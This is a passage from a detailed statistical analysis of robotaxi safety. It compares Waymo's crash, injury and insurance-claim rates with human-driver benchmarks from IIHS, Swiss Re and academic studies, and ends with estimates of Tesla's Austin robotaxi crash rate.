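Waymo's own counts do not rule out the suspicion. If Jang's ratio applies to the 88 injury crashes, other cars hit a Waymo from behind in about 78 of them, while human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 84. The human figure includes an upward correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the figure would be about 57, well below Waymo's. People probably report a sore neck after a bump less often than most injuries, so a national correction may be too small for this type of crash.

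### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers use state databases to count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes on surface streets in the counties where the fleet operates. They divide that count by the miles that humans drive on the same kinds of road. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal paper, applied this method to the fleet's first 56.7 million miles, and the current figures use the same methods.

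A county average would be unfair to a taxi fleet, which spends much of its time in dense districts where everybody crashes more. The researchers therefore reweight it with a method that Waymo credits to Chen and colleagues. They divide the map into small cells and compute

benchmark = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose a city has 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and its residents drive a quarter of their miles downtown. The ordinary average is 3. If the taxis drive three quarters of their miles downtown, the reweighted benchmark is 5. A fleet with a rate of 1 would then be 80% better than human drivers instead of 67%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can make up a large part of a published reduction.

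A Waymo crash counts as an injury crash if the federal report includes an allegation of injury, whereas a human crash counts only if police recorded an injury. This difference makes Waymo look worse. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police databases do not count such vehicles as crashed either.

The last adjustment applies only to the any-injury figure. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. The recorded ones are then 68% of the true number, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Undoing that step gives

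3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles
1 − 0.67 / 2.56 = 74%

| Area | Injury reduction with the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | 74% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 90% | 85% |
| Atlanta | 87% | 81% |
| Austin | 84% | 76% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 58% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 49% |

The correction matters most where the reduction is smallest. It also raises the number of injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided from about 510 to 841. This number is the difference between the crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have and those its own cars had.

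Some correction for unreported injuries is needed, because people do fail to report them. But the 32% figure is a national estimate from several sources, it has no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. The airbag comparison is the best check on the correction, because its benchmark is uncorrected and the severity of a crash that deploys an airbag is hard to dispute. That comparison still shows an 82% reduction.

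### Freeway miles

Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* points out that freeways have much lower crash rates than city streets. It is unclear whether Waymo also excludes freeway driving from its own mileage. The company describes the comparison as one of surface streets and calls its freeway mileage limited, but it does not separate out any freeway miles from the 271.3 million rider-only miles it reports for the five areas.

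If that total includes freeway miles, they make Waymo's rate lower than its rate on city streets, though probably not by much. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and the cars had no injury crashes there, the rate on the remaining streets would be 0.67 / 0.9, or 0.74 per million miles, still 80% below the benchmark. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo suspended freeway service in May 2026 over problems at construction sites, so the freeway share is unlikely to have grown much that spring.

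### The IIHS study

All these figures come from Waymo, which benefits from a low crash rate. In Infobae's *Los carros sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo responds that anyone can repeat the calculation, since it publishes the identifiers of the federal crash reports and the miles driven in each map cell. Repeating the calculation can reveal arithmetic errors, but a separate count that makes different choices is more useful for checking decisions such as the reweighting.

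IIHS made one from the federal crash reports of all driverless car companies from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, Teoh and colleagues had 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that did not happen on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a human was driving, plus two without a usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the fact that the car belonged to a company. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups. These 159 crashes made up 22% of those they reviewed. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of the 159, including 64 with no human driver in the car.

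Waymo drove 49.957 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the period. Human drivers in those urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles
Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles
Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32

For a ratio of two Poisson rates, the standard error of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the inverse counts:

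√(1/64 + 1/901,525) ≈ 0.125

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which is a crash rate 60% to 75% lower for Waymo. This interval accounts only for chance, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, since the human count is so large. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%, even though the original human average gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo drove little in those years.

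The result depends far more on the judgment about which crashes to count than on chance. Driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes in the sample. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, and counting only the 25 definite cases would put it 88% below. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the 372 were crashes that a reasonable person would report, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

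An error of that size is unlikely. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers coded as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so the coding is not arbitrary. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of sample and got 27% instead of 22%. If that difference applied evenly to Waymo, the reduction would be about 61%.

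Jang also found a weakness in any analysis that relies on the descriptions, because the operators write them. Of the crashes whose data fields named a police agency, the model labeled 46% as not reportable, and their descriptions never mentioned the police. This suggests some undercounting of Waymo's crashes.

IIHS found 14 Waymo injury crashes, 81% fewer per mile than for human drivers. Adding another seven crashes that had injuries of unknown severity or no clear record makes the reduction 72%. The counts for individual crash types are mostly too small to use. Driverless Waymos had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's later count of nine cyclist injury crashes, against 65 expected, is better evidence.

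IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, but that figure would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The fleet's 183 injury crashes would match the human benchmark rate only if it had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

Jang's comparison of crash types doesn't use mileage, so it can't show how often driverless cars crash. Human drivers' crashes often involve a turn across the path of an oncoming car, or only one vehicle. The share of driverless cars' crashes in 2021–2024 that involved such a turn was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. These results are consistent with Waymo's claim that its largest reductions are at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, and 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison involved Waymos. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because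 the language model's errors made that difference look smaller than it was.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury rate 84% below its benchmark.

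San Francisco is a more serious discrepancy, because Waymo claims a 90% reduction there.

| San Francisco | Waymo, any injury | IIHS, injury crashes | IIHS, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 82.4 million, to June 2026 | 16.0 million, to 2024 | 16.0 million, to 2024 |
| Human rate per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 | 2.40 |
| Waymo's rate | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% | 35% |

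Much of the gap disappears when both sides count only injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, a reduction similar to the one in Phoenix. The overall reduction was small because Waymo had a higher rate of crashes without a recorded injury, at 1.25 per million miles compared with 1.13 for human drivers.

That human rate is suspiciously low. In the Phoenix area, 29% of the police-reported crashes involved an injury, but in the San Francisco area 53% did. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer of the harmless crashes, since it's hard to believe that human drivers there have so few. The IIHS researchers still counted Waymo's equivalents by asking what a reasonable person would do. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 against California's $1,000, probably contributes too.

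The geography also differs. During the study, Waymo operated roughly within the city of San Francisco, but IIHS compared it with the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs. Waymo's benchmark follows the streets its cars use. It gives a human injury rate more than five times that of IIHS, and the correction for unreported injuries explains only a factor of 1.47. Denser streets presumably explain most of the remaining factor of 3.6, though that seems like a large effect for geography alone. IIHS may also have missed some human crashes, because California's records often lack coordinates and it had to match place names instead.

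The comparison also relies on an official mileage estimate for the San Francisco area that jumped by 28% in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in reporting. If the estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, the overall reduction would have been 41%. Chance adds more uncertainty, since 25 crashes are compatible with reductions from 4% to 58%.

Waymo's benchmark matches the streets in question better but depends on more assumptions. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the 76% from IIHS is a sensible, cautious figure. The 35% mainly reflects which minor crashes appear in police records.

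### Average drivers, fair weather and empty cars

Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Electrek argues that a driverless car should have to match a human driving as well as humans can. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. Both standards are fair, but the 82% reduction is measured only against current traffic.

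Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to compare its software with a stricter standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) took reconstructed fatal collisions and replaced one of the vehicles with either Waymo's software or a model of such a driver. In 16 conflicts started by someone else, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the driver model reduced it by 84%. The software therefore left less than half as much risk as the driver model, but 16 cases simulated by Waymo itself are weak evidence.

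A related objection, from critics cited by Infobae, is that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with an older human fleet mostly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. By Waymo's figures, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce all crashes by about an eighth, far short of 82%. Comparisons of insurance claims test the objection more directly because they can be limited to recent models.

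The mild weather in Waymo's cities also limits the result. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are likely quite a bit safer than humans in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today." A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened on slow streets, where crashes hurt fewer people. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's reweighting by location should remove part of this difference, but IIHS made no such adjustment.

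Not adjusting for time of day probably makes Waymo look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's taxis may drive more at night, which would make the human benchmark too low, or they may do relatively worse in the dark. Nobody outside the company can tell which without mileage by hour.

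Waymo's crash rate describes the service as it runs, including the help its cars get from remote staff. Some critics raise this help as an objection. It does not bias the crash rate of the service, but the rate does not measure the software alone and might change if Waymo had fewer people on call for each car.

Empty cars affect the comparison more, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Jang found that, among driverless crashes above a minimum severity, someone got hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference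 in severity between driverless and human crashes.

Jang's data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower Waymo's headline injury rate. The share of crashes with injuries was 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for occupied ones, about 1.6 times as high. Raising Waymo's injury rate by the same factor gives about 1.0 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that their deployment rate has fallen just as much. That is a good reply, although rates per mile don't account for the extra traffic from empty cars.

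### Deaths and the child in Santa Monica

The IIHS data can be used to check Waymo's view that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths. Human drivers on the surface streets in that study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's having none in its first 50 million was very weak evidence of a lower rate. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six.

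Two fatal crashes are known to have occurred in the five areas up to June 2026. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided at an intersection, killing one person and a domestic animal. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was the first fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle without a safety driver, and the Waymo was not responsible.

The second was in Arizona in September 2025. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell onto the road and was hit by an oncoming car, whose driver fled. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault. Waymo counts the worst injury in the entire crash sequence, whoever caused it, so this is probably the one serious crash included in its Phoenix figure.

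Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the human rate. The interval for two events runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six, so Waymo's death rate could be much lower than that of human drivers or about the same. A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, involved several vehicles and killed a pedestrian. Again, the Waymo did not appear to be at fault. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened after June and outside the five areas.

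In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old child at about six miles per hour in a school zone in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles. The child had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, opened an investigation. The low impact speed is consistent with hard braking, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. This is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, which weight them all equally.

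## Insurance claims and matched crashes

A crash rate per mile counts every crash a car is in, regardless of who caused it. Third-party liability claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because people make them against the insurance of whoever they think owes them for damage or injury. If a driver rear-ends a Waymo at a red light and hurts its passenger, the crash raises Waymo's injury rate, but the passenger would normally claim against the other driver's insurer. If the Waymo had turned across that driver's path, the claim would go to Waymo.

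Claims also don't depend on police reports. IIHS estimates that about half of all human drivers' crashes never reach police records, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, but a driver who wants someone else to pay for repairs still has to contact an insurer. People report to insurers more often and under more consistent standards than they report to the police, according to the first claims study of Waymo's cars, which Insurance Journal (2023) covered. Comparing claims therefore avoids the uncertain correction for unreported injuries that raises Waymo's human benchmark by almost half, although it still misses crashes that drivers settle in cash.

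### 25.3 million miles of claims

Waymo did both of its claims studies with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). The 2023 study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. Waymo announced the second study in *New Swiss Re study* (2024). It covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and its human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

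| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected of all human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) | Reduction against 2018–2021 models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% (78% to 95%) | 86% (73% to 94%) |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% (72% to 99%) | 90% (64% to 99%) |

The intervals here come from applying the Poisson formula to Waymo's counts and treating the human figures as exact. They show why the 100% reduction in injury claims in 2023 was so uncertain. By the rule of three, the upper limit for no claims in 3.8 million miles is 0.79 per million miles. The human rate in the later study was about 1.03, so the true reduction could have been as small as about a quarter.

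The last column shows that most of Waymo's advantage remains when it is compared only with newer cars. The percentages imply about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims for those cars over the same distance, roughly a fifth fewer than for drivers overall. Automatic braking and other driver assistance probably explain part of that difference, and the kind of people who buy new cars may explain some of it too. The newest cars in that baseline are now five years old, though, so Waymo's advantage over 2026 models might be smaller.

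Swiss Re adjusted the human claim rate to the ZIP codes where Waymo drives, for the same reason that Waymo reweights its crash benchmark by map cell. Swiss Re's match is probably less exact because insurers usually know more about where customers live than where they drive, so a downtown resident's quiet suburban miles count toward the downtown rate. That would make the benchmark for a downtown fleet a little too low and slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

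Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the company announced the results, and more could have arrived later, since people often claim months after a crash. Three more would have cut the reduction in injury claims from 92% to 81%. Waymo staff co-authored the research, though Swiss Re supplied the data on human drivers. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation because insurers keep claims files private, though they can repeat Waymo's crash comparison.

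Claims are also an imperfect measure of responsibility. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that insurers pay out for many reasons besides responsibility. A rich company may attract weak claims that nobody would bring against an ordinary driver, but detailed sensor recordings may discourage false claims. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

The number of claims doesn't determine their total cost. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxi companies lose in US courts. A few very large jury awards could outweigh the savings from many avoided bumper repairs. The risk of such awards matters a lot for insurance prices, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes.

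No larger claims study seems to have followed. Jang's 2026 actuarial paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, still relies on the 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance in Waymo's latest crash figures. At the same claim rates, the 271.3 million miles in those figures would have produced about 96 property claims and 21 injury claims, enough to narrow both intervals considerably. Waymo presumably has the later claims but has not published them. In July 2026 the insurers' association NAMIC was still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of such losses, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). Waymo and the insurer Allianz plan joint publications once they have enough operating data from Waymo's European launch,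 according to Cash.Online's *Autonome Robotaxis*.

Even a good claims record is hard to apply to a new city. Actuaries use a credibility weight, the share of an estimate that comes from a city's own record instead of the average for all cities. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles to calculate weights between 0.12 and 0.46 for four cities, so more than half of each estimate came from the all-city average. Compared with those hundreds of crashes, two injury claims provide almost no information about the risk in any one city, and each software update can change that risk.

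### Why crash records alone give no risk per mile

Most driverless fleets publish neither claims nor full mileage, so some researchers compare driverless crashes directly with human ones. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) used a design from medicine to do this in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. Medical case-control studies compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, to see which exposures are more common among the sick. In this study, the cases were 548 California crashes of vehicles with Level 4 systems, and the controls were crashes of human-driven cars.

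The researchers matched each automated vehicle's crash with five human crashes on the same kind of road, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. The human crashes were at the same place or at a similar place within five miles. The researchers chose five by increasing the number of matched crashes until the results stopped changing. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each circumstance changed the odds that a crash in the matched group was the automated vehicle's. An odds ratio of 1 means the circumstance was equally common in automated vehicle crashes and human crashes, after adjusting for the other variables.

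| Circumstance | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end crash | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Broadside crash | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The paper's abstract wrongly presents the dusk result as crashes occurring 5.25 times more often. Every vehicle in the data crashed, so the odds ratio describes only the mix of crashes, and the same mix can occur at very different levels of risk. Suppose a driverless fleet has 100 crashes, 10 of them at dusk, and human drivers have 1,000, 50 of them at dusk. The odds ratio is (10/90) / (50/950), or 2.1. The table keeps those crash counts fixed and changes only the miles driven.

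| | Miles at dusk (millions) | Other miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles at dusk | Crashes per million miles at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 25 | 475 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Driverless fleet, 20 million miles | 1 | 19 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Driverless fleet, 100 million miles | 5 | 95 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Driverless fleet, 100 million miles, a fifth of them at dusk | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

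With identical crash records, the fleet at dusk could be five times as dangerous as human drivers, equally safe, or four times as safe. Abdel-Aty and Ding write that direct comparisons are "not viable" because exposure differs so much. The favorable rain result needs the same caution, since a test fleet that stays parked in bad weather will have few crashes in the rain.

Studies of crash patterns in Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles have the same problem when they lack a comparison group. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) found that most crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, with a peak between 2 and 7 p.m. This may only reflect when the cars were on the road.

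The dusk finding also has weaknesses. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement shows that only 2.55% of the 548 self-driving crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the human crashes. The raw data therefore show the opposite pattern, and the fivefold increase appears only after matching and adjustment. Such a reversal can be legitimate, because matching removes differences in place and hour, but 14 crashes are little evidence for it. Low sun and long shadows could well confuse cameras, as the researchers suggest, so the idea is worth testing with better data.

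The turning result depends on records that may not be comparable. Human-driven vehicles were recorded as stopped before the crash in 0.16% of cases, compared with 16.5% for automated vehicles. Yet 45% of the human crashes were rear-end collisions, which very often involve a stopped car. The human records probably describe the driver who hit the other vehicle, while the automated vehicle's records describe that vehicle whatever its role. Some of the automated vehicles may also have been driven by a human at the time. In the wider dataset, when a vehicle with a Level 4 system hit the car ahead, a human was driving it 72% of the time.

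The supplement includes crash rates per mile for test vehicles and human drivers, but they count different kinds of crashes. California's test vehicles had 150 collisions in 5.96 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million. The human figures cover only crashes with an injury or death, which works out to 0.53 per million miles for 2019 (the table prints 0.05, ten times too low). Dividing one rate by the other would make the test vehicles look 47 times as dangerous, mostly because their count includes collisions that cause only scratches.

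### Making the two sets of crashes comparable

Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses more careful definitions. It starts with 3,773 federal filings on automated driving systems. Removing duplicates, parking-lot crashes and crashes without verified automation, among others, leaves 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. The data on human drivers come from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, which ends in 2024, so only 828 of the 2,450 crashes fall in the years that both datasets cover.

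A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers. Jang then applied two definitions of a crash serious enough for police records. One required at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and the other used a reasonable-person test like the one in the IIHS study. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared under both definitions.

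"Driverless" needed two definitions because Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a car with nobody driving, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only the "None" reports gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Including cars with a remote operator raises the total to 576, 79% of them Waymo's.

Towing caused a larger distortion. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when a human could still drive it. A minor bump that knocks a sensor can therefore count as a "tow-away" crash.

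| Crash type | Driverless share divided by human share | How firm the difference is |
|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | Appears under every definition |
| Turn across an oncoming vehicle's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | Appears under every definition, but depends on the coding |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 2.2 if any tow counts | Falls to 0.34 if only the other vehicle's tow counts |
| Backing | 10.3 if any tow counts | No crashes left if only the other vehicle's tow counts |

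If every tow is counted as a sign of severity, driverless cars appear to be very bad at reversing. That result and their apparent excess of sideswipes both disappear under the stricter definition, so no crash type in Jang's data is reliably over-represented among driverless cars.

The turning result is less certain than the single-vehicle one because the federal data fields can't confirm how well the language model identified turning crashes. As a check, Jang counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was making a left turn or U-turn. Even with this deliberately broad count, the driverless share was only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate, the ratio rose to 1.24, so the check can't rule out coding errors as the explanation for the result in that version of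 the comparison.

### Using struck cars as a stand-in for mileage

Quasi-induced exposure estimates how much a group drives from crash records alone. The idea is that a driver who gets hit through no fault of their own was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time, so such drivers are close to a random sample of everyone on the road. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* used it to estimate how much men and women drive. As Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, explain, the calculation has these steps:

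1. Take crashes between two vehicles in which one driver was clearly responsible and the other was not.
2. Find the group's share of the responsible drivers.
3. Find its share of the drivers who were not responsible, which stands in for its share of the driving.
4. Divide the share from step 2 by the share from step 3.

involvement ratio = (D1ᵢ / ΣD1) / (D2ᵢ / ΣD2)

D1ᵢ is the number of responsible drivers in group i, and D2ᵢ is the number who were not responsible. If driverless cars are the striking car in 12 of 10,000 rear-end crashes and the struck car in 100, the ratio is 0.12% / 1%, or 0.12. Every crash has one driver of each kind, so the two totals are equal and cancel out, leaving 12 / 100.

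Jang assigned roles by contact instead of responsibility, treating the striking car as D1, and obtained a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Without Waymo the ratio is 0.143, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45, so the result for the other fleets is much less certain. Jang took each car's role from the recorded contact areas instead of the descriptions. The contact areas identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking car, but the language model's classification matched in only seven of them, evidently because the operators' framing influenced it.

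The method fails if the struck drivers aren't a representative sample of drivers on the road. In 114,666 Michigan crashes, Zhang and colleagues found that men made up 62% of the blameless drivers in crashes caused by speeding, but 50% in crashes where someone failed to stop in time. The two kinds of crash therefore give different estimates of men's share of driving.

For driverless cars the assumption is even more doubtful, because the software controls everything about the car's driving that might affect whether someone hits it from behind. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, call the method "likely ill-suited" to such cars for this reason. Their objection is sound, though they work for Waymo, the one company whose mileage allows a detailed comparison. They point out that even cars with automatic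 emergency braking may get hit from behind slightly less often per mile, although an earlier study of them had assumed no effect.

The IIHS mileage data can be used to measure the error in the involvement ratio. Waymo's cars hit the car ahead at 0.09 times the human rate and were hit from behind at 0.60 times the human rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an involvement ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's 0.121. This ratio is higher than the actual relative rate of 0.09, so it understates Waymo's advantage. The ratio would overstate the advantage if abrupt braking made other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often, and the 0.60 estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small effect of that kind.

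### Where the methods agree and where they clash

The claims results fit the crash rates well. At its latest crash rate, Waymo would have had about 17 injury crashes in 25.3 million miles, and it had two injury claims over that distance. Human drivers would have had about 95 injury crashes, based on Waymo's benchmark rate, and 26 claims. Roughly one in eight of Waymo's injury crashes would have led to a claim, compared with more than one in four for human drivers. Waymo's share may be lower because other drivers cause most of its remaining crashes, but with only two claims, the difference could also be chance.

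For a crash type, the mix and the overall crash rate together give a rate per mile:

per-mile ratio for a type = overall per-mile ratio × ratio of shares

IIHS found that self-driving vehicles had 68% fewer crashes overall and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers. The single-vehicle share of self-driving crashes should therefore be 0.15 / 0.32, or 0.47, times the share for human drivers, which is within Jang's range of 0.19 to 0.56. This agreement supports both analyses' coding and human comparisons, but both use the same federal reports, so both would miss crashes that companies failed to report.

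The results on turning conflict. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that turning roughly doubled the odds that a crash involved an automated vehicle. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang does not consider the results directly comparable, because the earlier study matched crashes by circumstances and combined all kinds of turns. Jang's result is the better guide to recent driverless fleets, since it excludes cars with a human at the wheel. Neither study reports the risk per turn, and a taxi in a city center probably makes more turns per mile than a commuter.

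The formula for crash types doesn't work for dawn and dusk, because some fleets drive at those times more often than others. Even if the odds ratio of 5.25 were exactly right, converting it into a risk would require the number of miles that driverless cars and human drivers each drove at dawn and dusk.

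## Fleets that publish little mileage

Few operators publish their mileage in as much detail as Waymo, so outsiders often have to estimate it before they can calculate a crash rate. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, is the best-known case. It opened in June 2025 with Model Y cars. In each car, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could step in if the software failed.

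### Nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles

Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes to NHTSA for July to November 2025. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, sets them against roughly 500,000 miles, which gives about one crash per 55,000 miles, or 18 per million. The exact Poisson interval for nine events runs from 4.12 to 17.08, so the limits on the rate are

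4.12 / 0.5 = 8.2 and 17.08 / 0.5 = 34.2 crashes per million miles

That interval accounts only for chance, and the mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) put the fleet at about 700,000 paid miles through November, which lowers the rate to 13 per million. The Texas injury lawyer Angel Reyes notes in *What Is the Crash Rate of Tesla's Robotaxi?* (2026) that Tesla's chart of paid miles neither separates Texas from other places nor specifies whether it includes empty trips. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver, and including those miles would make Austin's rate look too low. If the chart leaves out empty trips, and half the driving was without a passenger, as it nearly is for Waymo in California, the calculated rate would be double the true one.

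The choice of mileage estimate affects the trend even more. Tesla reported five more crashes for December and January, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), and Fortune cites an estimate of 800,000 miles by mid-January. If the November total was 500,000 miles, the five crashes occurred over 300,000 miles and the crash rate hardly changed. If it was 700,000, they occurred over 100,000 miles and the rate roughly quadrupled.

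### Redoing the comparison with human drivers

Jacobs compares Tesla's rate with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate look nine times as high. But Tesla's nine crashes include any contact that meets the federal reporting criteria, such as driving into a metal chain at 6 miles per hour, while the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police.

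The human figure also counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved, so it is too low to compare with a fleet's crash rate. A better benchmark is the IIHS figure of 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles on surface streets in four urban areas, including Austin.

The remaining unknown is how many of the nine crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

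| Police-reportable crashes among the nine | Rate per million miles, if 500,000 driven | Relative to human drivers | Rate per million miles, if 700,000 driven | Relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 18.0 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 3.2 |

IIHS judged 22% of driverless companies' crashes reportable, and the same share of Tesla's nine crashes would be two. Two of the nine involved minor injuries, and others involved a cyclist and an SUV, so two to five reportable crashes seems a sensible guess. Over 500,000 miles, that puts the robotaxis at 1 to 2.5 times the human rate. Chance widens this range a lot. With two reportable crashes, the interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to more than 3.5 times it.

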